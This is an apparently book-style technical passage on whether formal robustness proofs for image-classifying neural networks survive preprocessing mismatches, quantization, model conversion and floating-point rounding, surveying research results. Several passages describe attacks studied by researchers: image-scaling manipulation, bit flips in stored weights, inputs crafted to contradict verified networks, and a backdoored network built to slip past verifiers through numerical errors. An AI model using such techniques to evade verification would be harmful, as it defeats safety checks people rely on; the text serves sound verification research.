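The radius rule assumes that the car uses the same preprocessing as the engineers who prepared the verified image. Often it doesn't, because engineers train networks with one set of libraries and deploy them with another. Let $e$ be the largest difference between the two versions of the preprocessed image $x^*$. A change of $\delta$ at the camera can then move the network's input by up to $K\delta+e$ from the centre of the verified ball, so the proof covers only

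$$\delta\le\frac{r-e}{K}.$$

If $e$ exceeds $r$, the proof doesn't cover even the unchanged camera image.

Resizing alone can cause this. When software shrinks an image, it should widen its filter in proportion so that every original pixel contributes to the result. Parmar and colleagues found that Pillow, a Python image library, does this, while OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow used fixed-width filters by default in the versions they tested. When they shrank photographs of faces from 1024 to 299 pixels across, PyTorch's bilinear result differed from Pillow's bicubic one by 37.66 decibels on their scale, or a root-mean-square difference of about 3.3 grey levels. The largest difference in an image is at least as big as its root-mean-square difference, so a ball with a radius of 2 levels would not contain such an image. Pillow's own bilinear and bicubic results differed by only about 1.3 levels,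 so the filter's width mattered more than its shape.

The filter's width can determine whether a distant lane line reaches the network. Suppose the line is one pixel wide, with brightness 1.0 on asphalt of brightness 0.2, and software shrinks the frame by a factor of three. A fixed-width bilinear filter reads only every third pixel, so the line keeps its full brightness if it falls on one of those pixels and vanishes otherwise. A widened filter always leaves a faint line, with brightness 0.47 in one pixel or 0.38 and 0.29 in two neighbouring ones. When the line vanishes, frames with and without it give the network identical inputs, so the network cannot distinguish them, whatever properties it has.

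An attacker who can edit the digital image before resizing can also exploit the skipped pixels, making the shrunken version look quite different from the full-size picture that a person sees. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), such attacks work regardless of which network follows. Defenders can use a scaling method that uses every pixel, filter the image first, or look for traces of the manipulation. Proving more about the network doesn't help, since the network may classify the shrunken picture correctly.

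### Measured losses

Several experiments have measured how mismatched preprocessing affects accuracy. *SysNoise* (2023) covers more than 20 networks. The experimenters trained each image classifier with one preprocessing pipeline, then tested it with four JPEG decoders, up to 11 resize methods and a conversion to YUV and back. Decoders differ because some use faster approximations and the JPEG standard doesn't require bit-exact results, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out. For *ML-EXray* (2021), Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues ran networks on Pixel phones and introduced one preprocessing error at a time. *MLModelScope* (2020) reports the effect of omitting centre cropping.

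| Mismatch | Network | Loss in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG decoder | ResNet-50 classifier | 0.98 on average | *SysNoise* |
| Resize method | ResNet-50 classifier | 0.75 on average, 1.69 at worst | *SysNoise* |
| Resize method | MCUNet, a classifier for microcontrollers | 4.02 on average, 9.31 at worst | *SysNoise* |
| Resize method | Faster R-CNN detector with ResNet-50 | 1.12 on average, 3.15 at worst | *SysNoise* |
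| Resize method | phone classifiers | 1 to 3 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Missing centre crop | classifiers | 1.45 to 7.5 | *MLModelScope* |
| Red and blue swapped | phone classifiers | 7 to 19 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Wrong normalization | phone classifiers | up to 20 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Image turned by 90° | phone classifiers | 21 to 39 | Qiu and colleagues |

The detector's losses are drops in mean average precision, a score that combines missed objects, false alarms and the accuracy of the boxes. Results for detectors vary. Qiu and colleagues also tested a Faster R-CNN and a detector called SSD, and found that a different resize function made a difference of only 0.1 points.

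Resizing methods with the same name can give different results in different libraries. In the *SysNoise* experiments, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's bilinear resizing scored 76.6% when tested with the same function and 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear function. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) describes a synthetic 6 × 6 image for which resizing methods produce drastically different results. The differences are much less visible on ordinary photographs, but they can still cause wrong predictions.

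The largest losses come from simple mistakes, which are the easiest to fix once someone notices them. They rarely trigger an error message, because the array still has the right shape. If a network trained on values from −1 to 1 receives values from 0 to 1, the picture is in effect washed out, but the network often still recognises it. Qiu and colleagues therefore record the output of each step on the phone and compare it with a reference pipeline. Engineers could measure $e$ in the same way.

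Swapping the red and blue channels has $K=1$, so it leaves the size of the ball unchanged. But it turns a red sign with values (200, 30, 40) into a blue one with values (40, 30, 200), so $e$ is 160 levels and the proof is about an image that the network never receives.

These experiments measured accuracy, not how many certificates remain valid. A one-point drop in accuracy means the answer changed on at least 1% of the images, and perhaps on more, since some wrong answers may have become correct. Networks trained against pixel attacks generally lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when the decoder or resize method changed. Choosing the resize method at random during training worked better. It kept ResNet-50's accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% on all six methods tested, compared with 72.1% to 76.6% when the network was trained only with Pillow's bilinear function. Such training makes average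 accuracy more stable, but it does not bound the change for any one image.

### Verifying the preprocessing with the network

Engineers can avoid the conversion by adding the preprocessing to the network file, so that the verifier analyses $f\circ g$. The specification then describes the camera image in grey levels, and nobody has to calculate $K$.

Including the resizing step in the verification can also prove more than the radius rule allows. When bicubic resizing halves a row of pixels, one output pixel can brighten by up to 1.25 times the largest change to any camera pixel. Two neighbouring output pixels cannot both brighten that much, because they share source pixels that would have to brighten for one and darken for the other. The two can brighten by at most 1.125 times on average. A norm ball at the network's input allows both to brighten by the full 1.25 times, but a verifier that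 includes the resizing step can rule that out.

Cropping, reordering colour channels, converting YUV to RGB, normalizing and resizing to a fixed size are linear apart from constant shifts, so verifiers can represent them exactly in the same form as ordinary layers. Tone curves need upper and lower bounds, like other nonlinear functions. For rounding, the verifier can add an unknown error between −0.5 and 0.5 to each value. This is sound, but it is loose because it treats the errors as independent. Demosaicing methods that choose a direction at each edge contain branches, which verifiers rarely support.

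Normalization needn't add any work for the verifier. If the first layer computes $Wz+b$ from the normalized input $z=(x-\mu)/\sigma$, then

$$W\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+b=\frac{W}{\sigma}\,x+\Big(b-\frac{W\mu}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which is a layer of the same size acting directly on $x$. The verification framework *DNNV* (2021) folds a similar operation inside networks, batch normalization, into the preceding layer, and turns it into a small convolution where no suitable layer exists. Convolutional layers need some care at the image border. They often pad the normalized image with zeros, and a zero there corresponds to the mean colour $\mu$ in the camera image, not to black.

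Including normalization in the network graph can still make verification slower or cause current tools to fail. CAISAR, a platform from the French research institute CEA-List, lets users write a specification in physical units and adds the normalization to the ONNX file automatically. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten ACAS Xu properties in *The CAISAR Platform*. Published versions of these properties use real distances and speeds, but the files that verifiers read contain normalized values. The verifier PyRAT proved six of the ten properties in normalized form, but only two with normalization in the graph, because it timed out on the other four. Another verifier, nnenum, settled all ten in normalized form. With the longer graph, it gave the same answer on seven, usually about as fast, and crashed on three because of a known bug in reading ONNX files. Marabou could not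 run the new graphs because it lacks an operation they need, and its Python version reported false counterexamples for three properties.

Alberti and colleagues attribute the overhead to their translation, which handles each input as a separate one-dimensional value, although verifiers work best on large arrays. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the tools are immature than that normalization inherently adds this much overhead.

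Input size is a more basic problem for camera images. In TIER IV's example, moving the specification from the network's input to the full frame raises the number of input values from 1.75 million to 7.4 million. The increase matters less when a few numbers, such as a rotation angle, describe the change to the image.

*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) instead kept the resizing outside the network. It shrank colour images from 224 × 224 pixels to 112 × 112 and converted them to grey beforehand, which reduced the number of inputs from 150,528 to 12,544 and allowed a smaller network. Conversion to grey is a weighted average, so its $K$ is 1. If the resizing also only averages pixels, a radius proved for the small grey image applies unchanged to the large colour one.

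Adding preprocessing to the graph closes the gap only if the car executes that graph. If the car still resizes frames with separate code, the verified resizing step is a model of that code, and engineers have to check that the two agree. Even a shared graph can give different results depending on the software and hardware that execute it. NVIDIA documents four rounding modes for nearest-neighbour resizing in TensorRT and supports only some combinations of settings on its DLA accelerator. Developers of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, corrected an optimization that interpolated 8-bit integers without first converting them to floating-point numbers. When enlarging the row 2, 7, 4 to six values, the optimized program returned 5 and 4 for two values whose exact results, 5.75 and 4.75, should round to 6 and 5.

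## Does a proof survive quantization and model conversion?

Even if the car's preprocessing exactly matches the verified version, the program that receives its output still differs from the function $f$ that the verifier analysed. One reason is quantization to 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the memory of 32-bit floating-point numbers and need simpler circuits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, a computer designed for 8-bit networks. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so quantization slightly changes almost every number in the network. Floating-point programs also round, but usually in far smaller steps.

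### One neuron in whole numbers

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, describe the scheme that PyTorch uses. It turns a real number $v$ into an integer $q$, and $q$ back into an approximation of $v$:

$$q=\mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(v/s+z),\,q_{\min},\,q_{\max}\big),\qquad v\approx s\,(q-z).$$

The *scale* $s$ is the distance between neighbouring values, and the *zero point* $z$ is the integer that stands for 0. Clipping replaces any integer outside the available range with the nearest one inside it.

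For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.46\,x_1-0.72\,x_2)$ might use 4-bit integers with a scale of 0.1 for its inputs, weights and output. The inputs use the integers 0 to 15 with a zero point of 5, which covers values from −0.5 to 1.0. The weights use −8 to 7 and the output uses 0 to 15, both with a zero point of 0.

| Number | Exact value | Integer | Value it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
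| $x_1$ | 0.83 | 13 | 0.8 |
| $x_2$ | −0.24 | 3 | −0.2 |
| first weight | 0.46 | 5 | 0.5 |
| second weight | −0.72 | −7 | −0.7 |

The hardware subtracts the zero points, multiplies and adds:

$$5\,(13-5)+(-7)(3-5)=54.$$

Each unit of this sum is worth 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so 54 stands for 0.54. The output has a step size of 0.1, so the hardware multiplies 54 by 0.01/0.1 to get 5.4 and rounds to 5, which stands for 0.5. The exact output is 0.5546.

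Rounding changes a value by at most half a step, here 0.05, but clipping has no such limit. An input of 1.3 would map to the integer 18, but clipping reduces it to 15, which represents 1.0.

Engineers can quantize a finished network (*post-training quantization*) or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it (*quantization-aware training*). Quantization-aware training usually preserves accuracy better, but neither method by itself guarantees that a proof about the original network holds for the quantized one.

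### The margin rule

As with other rounding, a proof survives quantization if its margin $m$ is more than twice $d$, the largest change in any score over the verified set. In the worst case the correct class $y$ loses $d$ and a rival $i$ gains $d$:

$$r(x)_y-r(x)_i\;\ge\;\big(f(x)_y-d\big)-\big(f(x)_i+d\big)\;\ge\;m-2d.$$

With $m=0.8$, a $d$ of 0.3 leaves a margin of 0.2, so the proof still holds for the quantized network. A $d$ of 0.5 gives a margin of −0.2, so the proof no longer guarantees that the quantized network is correct. The network may still be correct on the whole set, because the two scores need not move in opposite directions at the input where the lead is smallest.

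To use the rule, engineers need the verifier to report a lower bound on the lead, because a result of "proved" shows only that the lead is never negative. They also need a $d$ that holds for every input in the set, and comparing the two networks on test images gives only a lower bound on $d$. The remaining margin should be strictly positive, because scores stored as small integers often tie, and a program that breaks ties by taking the first class in the list can then return the wrong class.

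Finer rounding makes $d$ smaller. A lemma in *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) shows that rounding a network's parameters can keep its output within any chosen tolerance of the original if the number of bits per parameter grows roughly in proportion to the network's depth, ignoring logarithmic factors. A proof with a positive margin therefore survives sufficiently fine rounding of the weights. However, the lemma assumes exact arithmetic between the layers, and it doesn't establish whether 8 bits are enough.

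### More bits do not always help

*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a property that quantization breaks. A network returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-3x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+4x_2)$, which must be at least 2.7. At $x_1=0.749$ and $x_2=0.498$ the exact result is 2.745. Rounding both inputs down to multiples of 1/64 lowers it to about 2.69, which violates the property. Rounding them to the nearest multiple instead gives inputs of 0.75 and 0.5 and an output of 2.75, which satisfies it, so whether the property holds depends on the rounding method as well as the number of bits.

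A property that holds at one precision can fail at a higher one, as Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*. In their example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. If a specification requires at least 0.3, the exact value and the one-digit and three-digit roundings pass, but the two-digit rounding fails. They also constructed a small network whose robustness disappears at two digits and returns at three.

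Sena and colleagues measured the effect on two small classifiers. One identifies the species of an iris flower from four measurements, with 27 properties to check at word lengths from 6 to 32 bits. The other recognises vowels in 5 × 5 images, with 25 properties at 7 to 32 bits.

| Property | Holds at | Fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Iris versicolor, region of size 40% | 6, 8 and 12–32 bits | 7 and 9–11 bits |
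| Iris setosa, region of size 50% | 6, 7 and 32 bits | 8–31 bits |
| Vowel U, region of size 20 | 7, 8, 10 and 12–32 bits | 9 and 11 bits |
| Vowel A, region of size 20 | 7–13 bits | 14–32 bits, with timeouts at 17 and 20 |

At 6 bits, which leaves no bits for fractions, all 27 iris properties held. At 7 bits, eight of them failed. From 12 to 31 bits, the same three failed at every width. Most properties in both experiments kept the same verdict over nearly the whole range. Sena and colleagues suggest that the unstable properties concern regions so large that the network is close to losing its robustness. In the margin rule, $m$ is then close to zero, so a small $d$ can change the verdict.

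The verdict on the setosa property changes between 31 and 32 bits, which is odd because a quantization step at those widths is far below a millionth. The cause may be that the experiment replaced the network's smooth activation functions with lookup tables of two decimal places. A tiny difference can then select a neighbouring table entry and become a jump of up to about a hundredth. With a coarser table of one decimal place, one of the 75 vowel verdicts compared also changed.

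These classifiers are tiny, but results on larger ones are similar. Giacobbe and colleagues found that a digit classifier needs more bits for acceptable robustness than accuracy measures suggest. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) quantized another digit classifier to 4 and to 8 bits. The two versions scored 96.38% and 96.77% on ordinary test images, but the 4-bit version was clearly less robust, and the gap widened as the radius grew. An accuracy test after quantization can therefore miss the loss of a guarantee.

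### Verifying the integer network directly

Engineers can avoid the margin rule by proving the property again for the integer program. Giacobbe and colleagues did this with a *bit-vector* SMT solver, which treats each number as a string of bits and reproduces the hardware's additions, shifts and overflows exactly. Their main improvement was to add the terms of each neuron's long sum in pairs, then add those results in pairs, and so on, instead of adding the terms one after another. The solver then found every attack within 16 hours, whereas with the ordinary arrangement it timed out on every instance above 6 bits.

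Henzinger and colleagues shortened the solver's formula by using interval arithmetic to find the range of each neuron, then removing the cases that could not occur. For example, a neuron whose sum always lies between zero and its upper limit needs neither ReLU nor clipping. The method solved 81.3% of their problems about handwritten digits with this simplification and 22.5% without it.

Another approach uses integer linear programming, in which linear inequalities describe the network and its variables are whole numbers. Rounding fits this form well. In the example neuron, the rounded output $q$ is the only whole number with

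$$q-5.4\le 0.5\quad\text{and}\quad 5.4-q<0.5.$$

*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this encoding for networks whose scales are powers of two and whose zero points are all 0. Huang and colleagues extended it to PyTorch's arbitrary scales and zero points. They also added two quicker steps, a search for counterexamples and an interval analysis, so the solver handles only the cases these steps don't settle.

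Interval arithmetic suits integer networks because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so rounding both ends of a range is enough. Suppose each input integer of the example neuron may move by 1. The sum then lies within 5 + 7 = 12 of 54, so it is between 42 and 66. After rescaling and rounding, the output integer is between 4 and 7, so the output is between 0.4 and 0.7. In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) compute such ranges during training and adjust the weights until the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. Their verifier is complete and runs entirely on a graphics processor, which the solver-based methods cannot do. They note that low precision makes this kind of training difficult.

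| Work | Method | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | bit-vector SMT | 890 neurons, 6–10 bits | median of 3 hours 41 minutes per attack |
| Henzinger and colleagues | simplified bit-vector SMT | 52,650 parameters, 6 bits | on digits, 100% of problems solved at radius 1, 56% at radius 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues (QVIP) | integer linear programming | 858–894 neurons, 4–10 bits | about 100 times faster than Henzinger and colleagues' method |
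| Huang and colleagues | the same, with search and intervals | more than twice the size of earlier ones | up to 100 times faster than the solver alone |

"Solved" means that the tool found either a proof or a counterexample. Henzinger and colleagues solved 56% of the digit problems at radius 4, compared with 1% for the previous method. But a digit image has only 784 pixels, while the detector in TIER IV's example takes 1.75 million numbers as input.

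Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of its input. For real-valued ReLU networks and properties expressed as linear inequalities, verification is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe NP-complete problems are easier than PSPACE-hard ones.

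The theorem puts no restriction on the network's input. It allows output conditions built from bitwise operations and equality, a logic known as QF_BV2$_{bw}$, and it assumes that the problem statement writes constants and bit widths in binary. A short statement can therefore describe enormous words, since writing down a width of $2^k$ takes only about $k$ digits. The proof depends on such words, because it packs the values of a logical variable under $2^k$ different circumstances into a single word. If the width is fixed at 8 bits, a counterexample is short and easy to check, which puts the problem back in NP. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why 8-bit networks are slow to verify. Another observation by Henzinger and colleagues explains this better. ReLU has a single bend, but rounding turns it into a staircase, which methods built on straight lines handle badly.

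### Bounding the difference between the two networks

QEBVerif supplies the $d$ used in the margin rule. It takes the original network, its quantized version and a set of inputs, and tries to prove that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than a chosen bound for any input in the set.

Computing each network's output range separately and subtracting gives a loose bound on how much the outputs differ. If a score lies between 2 and 5 in both networks, subtraction allows a difference of 3, even if the two scores never differ by more than 0.1. QEBVerif instead analyzes both networks together, tracking layer by layer how far each neuron can differ from its counterpart. If the resulting bound is too loose, it uses a mixed-integer solver. QEBVerif also accounts for the rounding of values passed between layers, which earlier difference methods left out. In a small example by Zhang, Song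 and Sun, rounding only the weights caused an error of at most 0.044, while rounding everything raised that maximum to 0.067.

In the full experiments, with one hour per task, the layer-by-layer analysis alone settled 60.19% of the tasks. Adding the solver raised the share to 85.67%, or 88.59% when the solver was also given the intermediate difference bounds. This test did not include the largest network, which has about 4 million parameters. The layer-by-layer analysis proved 27 of 150 tasks on that network's 8-bit version.

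We can infer little from these shares about how many robustness proofs would carry over. For the digit classifiers, the bounds to be proved were 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Even the tightest bound is useful only if the original network's margin exceeds 2. For ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the bounds were between 0.05 and 0.4, and the analysis proved far fewer tasks when the input region was larger. At 8 bits, it proved 24 of 25 tasks at radius 3 but only 8 of 25 at radius 13.

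For classifiers, QEBVerif's definition of quantization error covers only the score of the predicted class, but the margin rule also needs bounds on the other classes' scores. If the predicted class's score can fall by 0.3 and another class's score can rise by 0.6, the margin can shrink by 0.9, so a margin of 0.8 is not enough. Engineers must either bound the change in every score or apply the difference analysis directly to the margin. The second option usually gives a tighter bound because it accounts for scores that move together.

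The QVIP paper raises a more general objection to this two-step route: quantization can make a fragile network robust, in which case there is no proof about the original to carry over. The margin rule can also fail to prove robustness when the quantized network is robust. Direct verification avoids both problems but must be repeated for every number format, whereas one proved margin for $f$ covers every quantized version with a sufficiently small $d$.

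### Pruning, fusion and conversion

*Pruning* deletes weights close to zero to make a network smaller. The margin rule applies here too, and we can calculate $d$ by hand. If a deleted weight of 0.02 multiplies a value that stays between 0 and 3 over the verified set, the neuron's sum changes by at most 0.06. If the later layers can enlarge a change by at most a factor of 4, calculated from sums of absolute weights as for resizing, then $d=0.24$ and a margin of 0.8 shrinks to 0.32. But engineers often retrain a network after pruning, which changes the remaining weights, so the calculation no longer applies.

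An old proof can still save work if only the early layers change. Suppose it showed that the later layers give the right class for every vector in some box. The engineers then only have to prove that the new early layers map the verified inputs into that box. Quantization usually alters every layer, which rules out this shortcut.

*Operator fusion* merges neighbouring layers so the hardware can compute them in one step. Merging a convolution with the ReLU after it is harmless in integers, because clipping at the zero point has the same effect as ReLU. Merging it with batch normalization is exact for real numbers, but it changes which numbers the hardware rounds. Suppose normalization doubles a weight of 0.46, and the hardware rounds to the nearest 0.1. Merging first gives 0.92, which rounds to 0.9. Rounding first gives 0.5, which doubles to 1.0. Huang and colleagues therefore merge the same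 layers in their verifier as in the deployed network.

Conversion to an accelerator's format can have a similar effect. If a chip supports only scales that are powers of two, the converter has to replace the example neuron's scale of 0.1 with one such as 1/8. With an input zero point of 4, the integers become 11, 2, 4 and −6, and the neuron's output becomes 0.625 instead of 0.5. Both versions are correct 4-bit conversions of the same neuron, but a proof about one doesn't cover the other. The width of the chip's internal registers matters too. By Henzinger and colleagues' formula, adding 1,024 products of 8-bit numbers safely takes 27 bits, so a 32-bit register is wide enough, but a 24-bit one could overflow.

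Converters and the programs that run their output also have faults. For example, one ONNX Runtime optimization returned 5 where the correct answer was 6. Such faults are easier to detect in integer networks than in floating-point ones. The order in which a chip adds integers doesn't affect the sum as long as nothing overflows, so engineers can require the converted program to match a reference bit for bit, and a mismatch means that the two programs differ in some other way. Matching on test inputs doesn't prove that they match on every input, so the proof should use the integers and rounding rules of the converted file, not those of the file the developers exported.

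Those integers can also change later, in the car's memory. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) addresses attackers who change them by flipping bits. The example neuron stores its first weight, 5, as the bits 0101. Flipping the first bit gives 1101, which stands for −3, and the neuron's output drops from 0.5 to 0.

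## Does a proof survive the arithmetic and code of the target computer?

Floating-point sums, unlike integer sums, depend on the order of addition, so two correct programs can run the same unquantized network on the same image and return different scores. Rounding and order of operations are among the main causes of what Cordeiro and colleagues call the implementation gap. The software that turns a trained network into machine code adds more differences, some of them caused by bugs.

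### One sum, three answers

A 32-bit floating-point number ("single precision") has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) but only the even ones just above that. The sum $2^{24}+1$ lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule rounds it to $2^{24}$, so subtracting $2^{24}$ gives 0. A 64-bit number ("double precision") has 53 digits, so the same calculation gives 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the subtraction comes first, as in $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$.

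With four numbers, $2^{24}$, 1, 1 and $-2^{24}$, single precision can return three different totals:

| Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|
| $((2^{24}+1)+1)-2^{24}$ | 0 |
| $(2^{24}+1)+(1-2^{24})$ | 1 |
| $((1+1)+2^{24})-2^{24}$ | 2 |

Every neuron computes a sum, often with hundreds or thousands of terms. A single processor core may add them from left to right. A graphics processor divides the terms among many threads and then combines the partial sums, so the grouping depends on how it divides the work. Software libraries also choose among several convolution algorithms based on the workload, including the batch size, which is the number of images the network processes at once. Switching a car from processing its camera images one at a time to processing them together may therefore change the order of addition inside every neuron. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, PyTorch lets engineers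 fix the choice of algorithm but ONNX Runtime does not, and an ONNX file doesn't record the order of operations at all.

### Inputs that contradict a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that small floating-point errors can contradict a verifier's result. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier built on a mixed-integer solver, on small classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images.

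1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify only just reported the network as robust around it. Ideally, dimming the image by another ten-millionth would have reversed the verdict.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the image in the norm ball where the correct class had its smallest lead, which was now close to zero.
3. They made random changes of up to $2\times10^{-7}$ to patches of that image and kept those that reduced the lead, until the real program returned another class.

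They tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five PyTorch convolution methods, 320 cases in all, and succeeded in 82. The Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate than the others, accounted for 32 of the successes. In 18 cases the third step was unnecessary because the program already misclassified the image from the second step.

All these proofs had margins near zero, so the margin rule would not have extended them to the deployed network. A looser verifier happens to avoid some of these problems. CROWN, which is incomplete, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still make it produce a false proof when they could design the network as well as the input.

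In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network to exploit numerical errors in a verifier. The network had a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, which the verifier missed because of errors in its mixed-integer solver. Szász and colleagues later obtained results on this network from eight verifier configurations. The three that missed the backdoor all rely on numerical optimization, and the other five found it.

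Better arithmetic in the verifier can prevent this second kind of mistake. The verifier Marabou, for example, can write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. One such checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't remove the problem that Jia and Rinard found, because that problem comes from rounding in the deployed network.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

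Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its proofs hold for the abstract network $f$, and *practically sound* if they hold for every output that the deployed network $r$ can return. When the order of addition can vary from run to run, $r(x)$ is a set of possible outputs, and the property must hold for all of them.

Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding. When they add two intervals, they round the lower end down and the upper end up, so the result always contains the exact value. However, it may not contain the value that the target computer returns. Suppose a verifier adds 1, 1, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$ in that order in single precision. Each intermediate result is exact, so the verifier reports the interval from 2 to 2. That is right for the abstract network, but a computer that starts with $2^{24}$ and then adds 1, 1 and $-2^{24}$ returns 0. If the verifier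 also uses this order, its interval widens at each rounding and the final interval is from 0 to 4, which covers all three results in the table.

Two propositions generalise this example. The first is that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier adds numbers in the same order as the computer, with the same precision and rounding. If the computer may use several orders, the verifier gets a valid lower bound by following the one with the lowest result. Finding that order is hard. Adding from the largest number to the smallest doesn't always give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. The second proposition is that if the computer may use any order, there are always some inputs and some verifier order for which the interval misses a possible output. This also applies to more elaborate methods. On a plain sum, CROWN and DeepPoly reduce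 to interval arithmetic, and DeepZ produces wider intervals that can still miss an output.

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues modified a digit classifier so that its answers depended on the result of such a sum. In one version the sum was $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, with identical weights. Three other versions reacted to the order of addition. The easiest of them for a verifier to detect gave these accuracies:

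| Software and processor | One image at a time | Ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

In three of the four rows, changing the batch size alone was enough to make the classifier work or fail.

The researchers then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of them. All ten handled the easiest order-dependent network correctly, and four also handled the next one, a result Szász and colleagues attributed to luck. All ten failed on the hardest order-dependent network and on the precision-dependent one. On the precision-dependent network, most of the verifiers computed in 64-bit arithmetic, where $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ is exactly 1, so their bounds excluded the 0 that a 32-bit computer returns.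 The hardest order-dependent sum adds 512 ones before adding and subtracting $2^{24}$, and an interval calculation reaches 0 only if $2^{24}$ comes first or second.

That last network classified 98.11% of images correctly in all eight environments tested, so its bad behaviour never appeared in these tests. The result still disproves practical soundness, because the summation order that triggers the behaviour is legitimate.

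### How large are ordinary deviations?

Szász and colleagues built these networks to mislead verifiers, so their results don't show how often rounding affects normally trained networks. The best evidence on that comes from Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that assumes real arithmetic on three image classifiers. For all three, he found pairs of images that contradict its certificates, but the distance between the two images was tiny in the usual floating-point formats.

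| Number format | Distance between the two images |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | $10^{-16}$ to $5\times10^{-15}$ |
| 32-bit | $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| 16-bit | $4\times10^{-4}$ to $9\times10^{-3}$ |

For comparison, changing one pixel value by one grey level moves an image by 0.0039 on this scale, about 2,000 times the largest 32-bit distance. In 16-bit arithmetic, the distances reach the size of changes a camera can record. That matters because chips built to speed up neural networks often use short number formats.

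Murray also searched at the much larger radii normally used for these classifiers, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, he found no ordinary 8-bit image that contradicted a test image's certificate. The search could have missed some, and the classifiers are small, but the result suggests that rounding rarely matters for an ordinary 32-bit network whose certificates have some slack.

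Manino and colleagues report a similar result using a different method. They translated networks from the verification competition into C and replayed the counterexamples that real-arithmetic verifiers had found. For 206 of 208 violated properties, the C program also violated the property. Larger figures in the literature often measure something else. For example, the 2.9% difference in accuracy between platforms cited by Cordeiro and colleagues comes from repeating the training, not from running one trained network twice.

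Neither an accuracy test nor a real-arithmetic proof can identify which networks have large rounding errors. Murray showed this by adding one million to the output of every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelling it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the original values, just as it removes the 1 in $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another ordinary image within the certified radius that the program classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 classifier invalidated at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%. A car manufacturer that buys a network from an untrusted supplier therefore needs some bound on the network's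 rounding errors.

### Fixing the order or bounding the error

The positive proposition of Szász and colleagues suggests one solution, to make the target computer deterministic and have the verifier repeat its operations in the same order. The proof then holds only for that configuration. A new library version, batch size or processor could change the order, and engineers would have to run the verifier again.

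Another solution is fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as multiples of a fixed step, as quantization does. Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit from floating-point hardware. Suppose all weights and inputs of a layer are multiples of 1/16. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of 1/256. If the hardware's total error is always below 1/512, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of addition. However, the coarser numbers may make the network less accurate.

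A third approach accepts that the order is unknown and bounds the error over all orders. If a neuron adds $n$ products $w_iz_i$, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

$$\gamma_n\sum_i|w_i z_i|,\qquad \gamma_n=(1+u)^n-1,$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding, $2^{-24}$ in 32-bit and $2^{-11}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. (The formula leaves out a minute extra term for numbers very close to zero and assumes that nothing overflows.) For $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$, it allows an error of about 6, while the actual error is at most 1. For a more typical neuron with 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 10, the bound is 0.0006 in 32-bit arithmetic but 6.3 in 16-bit arithmetic, which is too large to be useful.

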